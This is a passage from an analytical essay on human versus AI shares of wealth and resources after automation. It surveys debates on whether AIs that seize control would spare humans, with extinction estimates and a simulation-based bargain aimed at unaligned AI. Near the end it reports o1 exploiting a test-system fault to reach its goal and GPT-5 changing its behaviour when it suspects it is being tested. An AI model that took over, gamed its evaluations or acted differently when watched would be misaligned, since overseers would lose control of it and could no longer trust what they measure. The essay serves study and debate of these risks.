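Different saving habits are enough to produce such a gap. If every investment earns 20% a year, humans who spend a quarter of their income see their wealth grow by 15% a year, while AIs that reinvest everything see theirs grow by 20%. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy. If investments earned 100% a year, the same habits would create a gap of 25 points, and the human share would fall to 6% in 20 years instead of 100 years.

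The decline almost stops if humans don't spend more as they get richer. In the example with 20% returns, if they keep spending the same amount as in the first year, their spending soon becomes negligible next to their income, and their share never falls below 87%.

Trammell and Patel expect that if nobody redistributed wealth, the future would belong to those who start out richest, save the most, bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take enough risk to grow quickly but not so much that they go bust. They mostly have wealthy families and foundations in mind, but an AI that owned property could fit the description better than any family, because it needn't die or divide its estate. Trammell and Patel also note that AIs may find it easier than people to commit to a policy. Patel later asked Trammell and the economist Alex Imas what would happen if some humans or AIs valued accumulating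 wealth for its own sake. By the essay's reasoning, such owners would end up with almost everything.

A large human share would also not mean that most humans owned much. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that US households hold in public companies, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of what the poorer half owns is housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. *Life after work*, from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, predicts that people with low wages will still have far greater wealth than today, because they can also live on investments, rent and government payments. That income would go only to people who own assets or whose government pays them.

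### Ems and their landlords

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which human emulations, or ems, replace human workers. Companies copy the best few hundred people in huge numbers, until an em's wage barely covers the cost of running it. Living humans all have to retire. But in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast", because they own assets in an economy that he thinks might double every month.

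Hanson gives no figure there for the human share. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), takes the scenario to mean that living humans own most of the wealth even though ems vastly outnumber them. Low em wages would help preserve that split, because ems who earn only enough to exist have nothing to invest. The split looks different if ems count as humans. In a passage Econlib quotes, Hanson says the "tiny fraction" of future humans who aren't robots might live well, while most of our recognisable descendants live near subsistence.

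Caplan doubts that the ems would respect this arrangement for long. At 1,000 times human speed, a thousand em generations pass in one human generation, so even a small risk of conflict in each adds up. A 0.1% risk per 30 years of em time becomes 63% over 30 calendar years. Hanson could answer that the em era may last only a year or two, which would reduce the risk to between 3% and 6%, but he says he doesn't know what would come afterwards.

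### How owners lose their share

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) compares humans who live off an AI economy to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, because factories and railways, which other people built, earned far more than farmland.

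The aristocrats might have kept their position if they could have bought a share of every new business, as an index fund does with large companies today. But most growth came from new firms, many of which paid for their expansion with their own profits and needed few outside investors. Similarly, most people today can't invest in private firms, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel.

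Trammell and Patel conclude that the richest humans will own nearly everything, while Beren expects AIs to. They disagree mainly about whether AIs can keep any of what they earn. Trammell and Patel imagine AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and leave to their children. Beren imagines independent AIs that trade with human investors. To capture all the value, the investors would have to know exactly how much each deal was worth to the AI and charge that much. They couldn't know this in a new and fast-changing industry, so the AIs would keep some of the gains and invest them.

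Beren argues that losing even 1% in each round would shrink the human share geometrically, and that the original owners would lose nearly all their economic power within a few "economic generations". How fast this happens depends on the size of the loss. Suppose AIs capture a fraction *q* of the growth on human capital and all the growth on their own. Then

human share after *n* doublings of the economy = starting share × 2^(−*qn*)

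If *q* is 1%, the human share halves after the economy doubles 100 times. That takes more than 2,000 years if the economy grows 3% a year, but about eight years if it doubles every month. Beren thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If *q* is 50%, the human share falls below 1% after 14 doublings.

In the discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, some readers pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only families that survived revolutions and land reform. Another reader's more serious objection was that if people learn to build AIs that reliably serve their owners, humans with 90% of the capital will also have 90% of the AI managers and investment advisers working for them, whereas the aristocrats had no such help from the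 industrialists. Humans would then not be at an information disadvantage, and their agents would not keep part of the profits.

Beren's forecast therefore depends on AIs with long-term goals of their own. He sees little direct economic reason to build them and wants governments to prevent it, though he expects some to appear eventually. A reader answered that companies will want such AIs for the same reason they want employees who can pursue a long project without supervision.

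### Ownership without control

Beren thinks humans could lose practical control of their assets long before they lose their shares and title deeds. He notes that shareholders already have much less control over a company than its managers do, and that AI managers would be faster and better informed.

Kulveit and colleagues call a wider version of this process gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require AIs to plot against anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Automation removes that need. It also weakens the owners' control, because a company that waits for human approval is at a disadvantage.

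They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich or grow richer but have less and less influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment when people compete for something in fixed supply. In the table of human shares, human wealth grows 150-fold in a century while total wealth grows about 2,300-fold. If land always makes up the same fraction of total wealth, its price also rises about 2,300-fold, and human wealth will buy only about a sixteenth as much land as before. People who already own land can keep it, but tenants may be unable to afford anywhere to live.

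Taxes could prevent this. Shulman points out that some governments already spend half of their country's output. If output grew a hundredfold and they kept redistributing the same fraction, the average citizen would be far richer than today. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that once American billionaires' wealth has doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

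A small tax could also stop the human share of wealth from falling to zero. Suppose AIs' wealth would grow 5 percentage points a year faster than humans' without the tax, but governments take 0.5% of AIs' wealth each year and give it to humans, who save as much of their income as before. The human share then settles at 10%, which is the tax rate divided by the difference in growth rates.

But governments would have to keep collecting the tax. Trammell and Patel expect owners to avoid taxes by investing elsewhere, which they could do faster with higher returns. At 5% a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries needs about a decade to double the holdings in one of them by reinvesting all income there. At 100%, it takes a year at most. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some countries that depend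 on oil revenue.

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because of the damage they could do, even if nobody needs their work. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus. A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that viruses endanger humans much more than they endanger governments that run on machines. The commenter added that if such threats worked, governments would want fewer humans at large and might prefer a small population of brains in vats. The commenter expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

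Nobody has estimated how fast humans would lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including too little about the social processes they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, including AIs' share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

### Claims on space

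Even a secure share of everything on Earth could become a tiny share of the total if the economy expands into space. The table assumes that humans keep 90% of the wealth on Earth.

| Wealth in space compared with wealth on Earth | Human share if humans own none of it | Human share if humans own 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| The same | 45% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 8% | 17% |
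| 1,000 times as much | 0.09% | 10% |

Natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel think this share may stay low for a long time but will rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. By then, the claims that people or AIs made on asteroids and sunlight while these were cheap could determine who owns nearly everything.

Whoever had the fastest-growing industry would probably make those claims first. Trammell and Patel say that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and that machines in space could be outside any government's reach. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies". If AIs could own property and grew richer faster than humans, they could make the first claims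 instead.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of races to grab resources in space and calls for work now on a legal framework for claims to them. It argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If so, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate might come too late.

Shulman suggests that countries could divide wealth in space among themselves or give part of it to individuals. Something similar could happen on Earth, where most natural resources lie in international waters. If waste heat limits how much industry the planet can support, countries could receive permits to release heat in proportion to their human populations. People would then have a claim to resources because they are alive, whatever capital they own. Even if humans received only 1% of the Sun's output and divided it equally, each person would have about 24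 times as much power as the whole world uses now.

### What human owners would run

Humans could occupy much more than they own, or much less. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, at least for a while. Humans would then occupy most of the planet's land even if they owned little of the em economy. Conversely, an investor could own a fleet of solar collectors near Mercury and live in a small flat.

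Most owners would probably use most of their computers to earn money, so even if humans owned a large share of all computing, little of it might run human minds. Suppose humans own 42% of computing, the same as their share of wealth after 50 years in the table. If they use a quarter of it for their own enjoyment, and a tenth of that quarter for uploads of themselves and their relatives, those uploads use about 1% of all computing. Owners who reinvest more would end up with more computers but use a smaller fraction of them for their own enjoyment.

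If emulated human minds ("ems") are the best workers, as in Hanson's economy, much of the world's computing would run them even if no owner cared about them. Investors would run ems for profit and replace them once another kind of AI could do the same work with less computation.

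## Whether AIs in control would leave humans a small share

Property rights protect people only while someone enforces them. If AIs took full control and ignored human claims, humans would get whatever the AIs chose to leave them. Because humans could live on a tiny part of the Sun's energy, some people expect even indifferent AIs to leave them that much. Others think indifferent AIs would take everything, so human survival would depend on whether AIs care about humans at all.

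### A billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans would get nothing. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth, it would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth and which he doesn't give to everyone who asks.

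Yudkowsky's point is that the size of a fortune doesn't explain where any particular $77 goes, not that rich people never give money away. Even if Arnault spent everything at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could buy. Likewise, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spend anything on humans.

Trade might let humans keep a share, because two countries can both gain from it even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each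 country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

This shows that trading can be better for Freedonia than leaving Sylvania alone, but not that trading is better than taking Sylvania's land. Earth receives enough sunlight per person to power about a million AIs as efficient as a human brain. Trade would protect a person only if they could produce more of what the superintelligence wants than those million AIs could.

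An AI might also be satisfied with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. An unambitious AI might find it convenient to build an ambitious one to serve it. A single AI with unlimited wants would be enough to use up the sunlight. This is a good argument against expecting every AI to have modest wants, but an ambitious AI could still want some things that involve humans.

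In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would keep them, as people keep horses that no longer do useful work. He doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

### How little concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that killing humans would give AIs only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on goals such as preserving nature and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. With so few resources at stake, even a very weak preference for or against humans would matter more.

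Once AIs can leave the solar system, Earth's sunlight becomes a much smaller share of the resources they could use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, cites a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for the figure of about 4 billion galaxies that a civilization from Earth could still reach. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

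AIs would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow AIs' industrial growth by less than a month. He estimates that another galaxy becomes unreachable every few years. The table is based on the assumptions that one is lost every three years and that all stars are equally bright.

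| What AIs would give up | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | The output of all reachable stars |
| The Sun | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | All reachable stars |
| One month | 7 × 10⁻¹² | All reachable galaxies |
| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | All reachable galaxies |

Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of AIs' long-run resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

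A trillionth of the reachable stars is 400 million stars, far more than humans need. But an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources would accept a delay of about four days, but not a month. It might therefore scan everyone's brain and use up the planet, then keep the eight billion human minds running on a negligible share of its computers.

### Concern picked up in training

Christiano gives his fullest argument for such concern in a debate with Soares reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?*. By "kindness" he means the fraction of its resources an agent would spend helping any existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. Humans are the only available example of highly intelligent minds, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have less than a millionth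 as much kindness as humans.

His argument relies partly on minds being messy. If an AI has a million separate preferences, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind in this sense, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Competition would hardly remove this kindness, because it uses so few resources that selection against it is extremely weak.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents of human history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. He thinks machine learning is very unlikely to reproduce them. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list, because if many separate causes can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have some of those causes or similar ones. AIs learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward the AIs for being kind to humans.

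Christiano does find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to notice when being kind didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. Christiano thinks this continued training would eventually eliminate kindness if it often put kind AIs at a serious disadvantage.

### Concern that takes the wrong form

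Soares accepts that humans might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thinks there are many ways to "satisfy" a weak agent, and most would go badly. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, has to decide whether the baby should grow up.

He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expects that people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. Even when a goal takes almost no resources, an agent may prefer to use them for something similar that it likes better. An AI with some interest in humans might therefore replace them with beings that suit it better, much as people who love nature might still remove parasites from it.

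In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them because they are so numerous. These are examples rather than predictions, since they expect AIs not to care about people's freedom at all.

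The examples weaken the case for a good outcome more than the case for survival. Under an AI that enforced outdated values, humans would still be alive and have some share of resources. An AI that prefers altered humans or substitutes is a more serious possibility for a forecast of that share, because these replacements could take all of it.

An AI could also acquire a small amount of malice. One reader asked Christiano why a trillionth of an AI's preferences couldn't consist of enjoying its enemies' suffering. He answered that training gives an AI little reason to develop spite, but he thinks AIs could well have preferences about humans that conflict with human survival.

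### Payment from aliens and simulators

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if someone else would pay for it. For instance, it could keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell to any aliens who want to rescue them. Soares considers such a sale plausible. But the scans could stay in storage for millions of years, and during that time humans would use no computation.

Another possible payer is whoever might be simulating the AI. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* addresses this idea to AIs directly and warns them that their world may be a simulation that tests their benevolence. David Matolcsi turns the idea into a definite bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024):

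1. Some civilizations build AIs that share their aims, and go on to settle much of the universe.
2. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in such detail that a young AI can't tell the simulation from reality.
3. If an AI takes over a simulated society, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must alter itself, before it becomes much more intelligent, so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years.
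4. The simulators give an AI that passes 10 real planets. They stop one that fails, and the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is simulated. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11.

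Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations that succeed, *n* the number of simulated takeovers that each of them runs, and *R* the reward in planets. For each civilization there are, on average, 1 − *p* real takeovers and *pn* simulated ones. If the AI is equally likely to be in any of them, sparing Earth pays when *pnR* > 1 − *p*, or

*nR* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The left side is the number of planets each successful civilization gives up if every simulated AI passes. The right side is the number of failed civilizations per successful one. Successful civilizations therefore have to give up at least one planet for every Earth they save. If 10% of civilizations succeed, each successful one has to give up at least nine planets, and if 1% succeed, at least 99.

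In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argues against hopes of this kind. Matolcsi thinks many of Soares's objections apply only to greedier bargains, such as asking an AI for half the universe while offering it less than half in return. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world splits into branches when an event has several possible outcomes, and humans might succeed in some branches and fail in others. In later comments, Soares objected to the idea that humans might get help from other branches.

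Soares points out that a 20% chance of success needn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be almost the same in all of them. If success takes 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, there are about 4 × 10²² failed branches for each successful one. A successful civilization with 4 × 10²⁰ stars could then offer each failed branch only a hundredth of a star. That is still about 3,500 times the mass of the Earth, which is enough for a planet, but if success took another 12 coincidences, the share would be too small for one. Matolcsi doubts that success is so improbable, and sees no reason to count only branches that split off after today, since more of those that split off 200 years ago might have succeeded.

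Soares also argues that successful humans would have to guess what a distant AI wants, and might prefer to spend their planets on something else. In Matolcsi's version, humans don't need to guess, because the simulated AI gets the planets and decides how to use them. Matolcsi adds that a small number of people could fund the simulations, and that he would contribute.

Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that an AI able to imagine simulators who reward kindness can also imagine beings who would be upset if it spared humans. The resources humans occupy on Earth would be especially useful to the AI early in its expansion. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans have as much reason as any unfriendly AI to simulate this period, and probably more. If so, simulators who like humans would not be a remote possibility.

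The bargain also depends on future civilizations running many simulations of our time, which may not happen for the reasons given earlier. Even if they did, the simulations would add little to the share of computation that goes to human minds, since a planetary-mass computer could run each one in far less than a second.

### Alive but permanently minor

Humans could also survive and live well without ever having much of the universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as the likely result if companies soon build AIs that can develop technology without human help. It compares AIs' attitude to humans with people's likely attitude to an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. People probably would not let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

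According to the essay, humans would be better off because superintelligent AIs would have no use for them. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them. AIs that kept humans for the humans' own sake could easily give them excellent living conditions, but a person with a small allotment of matter could never grow into a mind as powerful as the leading AIs. After the stars burn out, a small allotment would also limit how long a civilization could last.

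If humans received one of the 4 billion galaxies, their share would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about half the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But because the total is so much larger, the galaxy would provide about 2 × 10²⁰ times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. Divided equally, it would give each person alive today about 12 stars.

One reader objected that this outcome needs a delicate balance, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But estimates of the resources needed to keep humans alive suggest that a wide range of allotments would produce it. If sustaining uploads took a trillionth of all resources, any allotment between a trillionth and a thousandth would keep humans alive in some form and leave AIs with at least 99.9%. The essay's author assigns about 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity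 getting a significant part of the reachable universe, and most of the rest to permanent disempowerment.

How bad this would be depends on what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humans kept only a millionth or a billionth of the universe. Someone who mainly wants their family to have long, happy lives might be satisfied with far less.

The essay recommends waiting to build such AIs. If one galaxy becomes unreachable every three years, waiting 1,000 years would lose about 330 of the 4 billion galaxies, or less than a ten-millionth. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile for the long-term future if it raised humanity's expected share even slightly, although people alive today could miss out on medical advances.

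### Surviving the transition

Many people could die while AIs were taking control, even if keeping humans alive afterward would take few of the AIs' resources. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%, but doesn't think indifference is the main reason. AIs at war with one another might need Earth's resources quickly. Weaker AIs might kill people to carry out a threat, or because they couldn't control people any other way.

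A delay could matter much more to an AI at war with other AIs. Losing a month would barely reduce what AIs as a group eventually get, but it could greatly affect which AI gets it. If industry doubled every month, an AI that lost a month by sparing Earth would end up half as large as a rival that had started level with it, so the delay would deprive it of half its resources instead of a few trillionths.

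Impatience has a similar effect. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by about 0.08%. That loss is more than 800 million times as large as a trillionth, so a very weak concern for humans wouldn't be enough to make it accept the delay. Greenblatt also considers an AI that has some concern for humans but never gets around to acting on it, as people and organisations often neglect very small priorities.

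He thinks AIs that had taken over would have about an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own values or from outside compensation. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that it would protect humans is roughly 70%. Allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds another 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or drastically change people, and about 5% for the takeover itself.

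These figures add up to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. If humans don't go extinct, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of all people. He counts uploading people against their will as death, and calls the estimates low-effort and very speculative. One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that figure would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover.

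*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) argues that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which a moderate fraction of people die. In Levin's view, humans would fight back, so factories could kill them as a side effect only if AIs had disempowered everyone almost instantly. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is far more likely than survival, but in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say their book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

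### Zero or not zero

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that an AI with no reason to spare humans would not spare them. Yudkowsky also accepts that humans would need only a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth if an AI wanted to keep them alive. Outside wars and races, they therefore disagree mostly about whether an AI would care about humans at all and, if it did, whether it would care about living humans as they are.

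Present AI models provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky cites a security test given to OpenAI's 2024 model o1, in which the target had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system, used it to start the target, and got the answer from it. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training AIs on hard problems makes them more tenacious. The episode suggests that later AIs might pursue their goals very thoroughly, but it isn't evidence about whether those goals would include concern for humans.

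A more direct test would measure what an AI agent gives up to help a weaker party. Researchers could give the agent a million units of a resource that it needs for its task, then let it save the weaker party by giving up one unit. If it reliably did so, and had no other reason to, it would care enough to give up at least a millionth of its resources in that situation. Researchers could look for weaker concern by requiring a smaller sacrifice. A refusal would show only that the agent's concern was too weak to justify the sacrifice, not that it was zero.

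Most current models try to please a user or developer, so paying might only show that they expect people to approve. They may also notice that they are being tested. A note to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of test. Yudkowsky and Soares add that kindness from today's AIs is weak evidence about AIs that are much more intelligent and have many more options.

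Comparing successive models would help show whether training eliminates kindness as AIs become more capable, which is one part of the dispute. If it does, newer models should make sacrifices for humans less often than older ones when they believe nobody is watching. If newer models kept making them as the sacrifices grew and the task became harder, that would support Christiano's view that ordinary training can leave some concern for humans in place.
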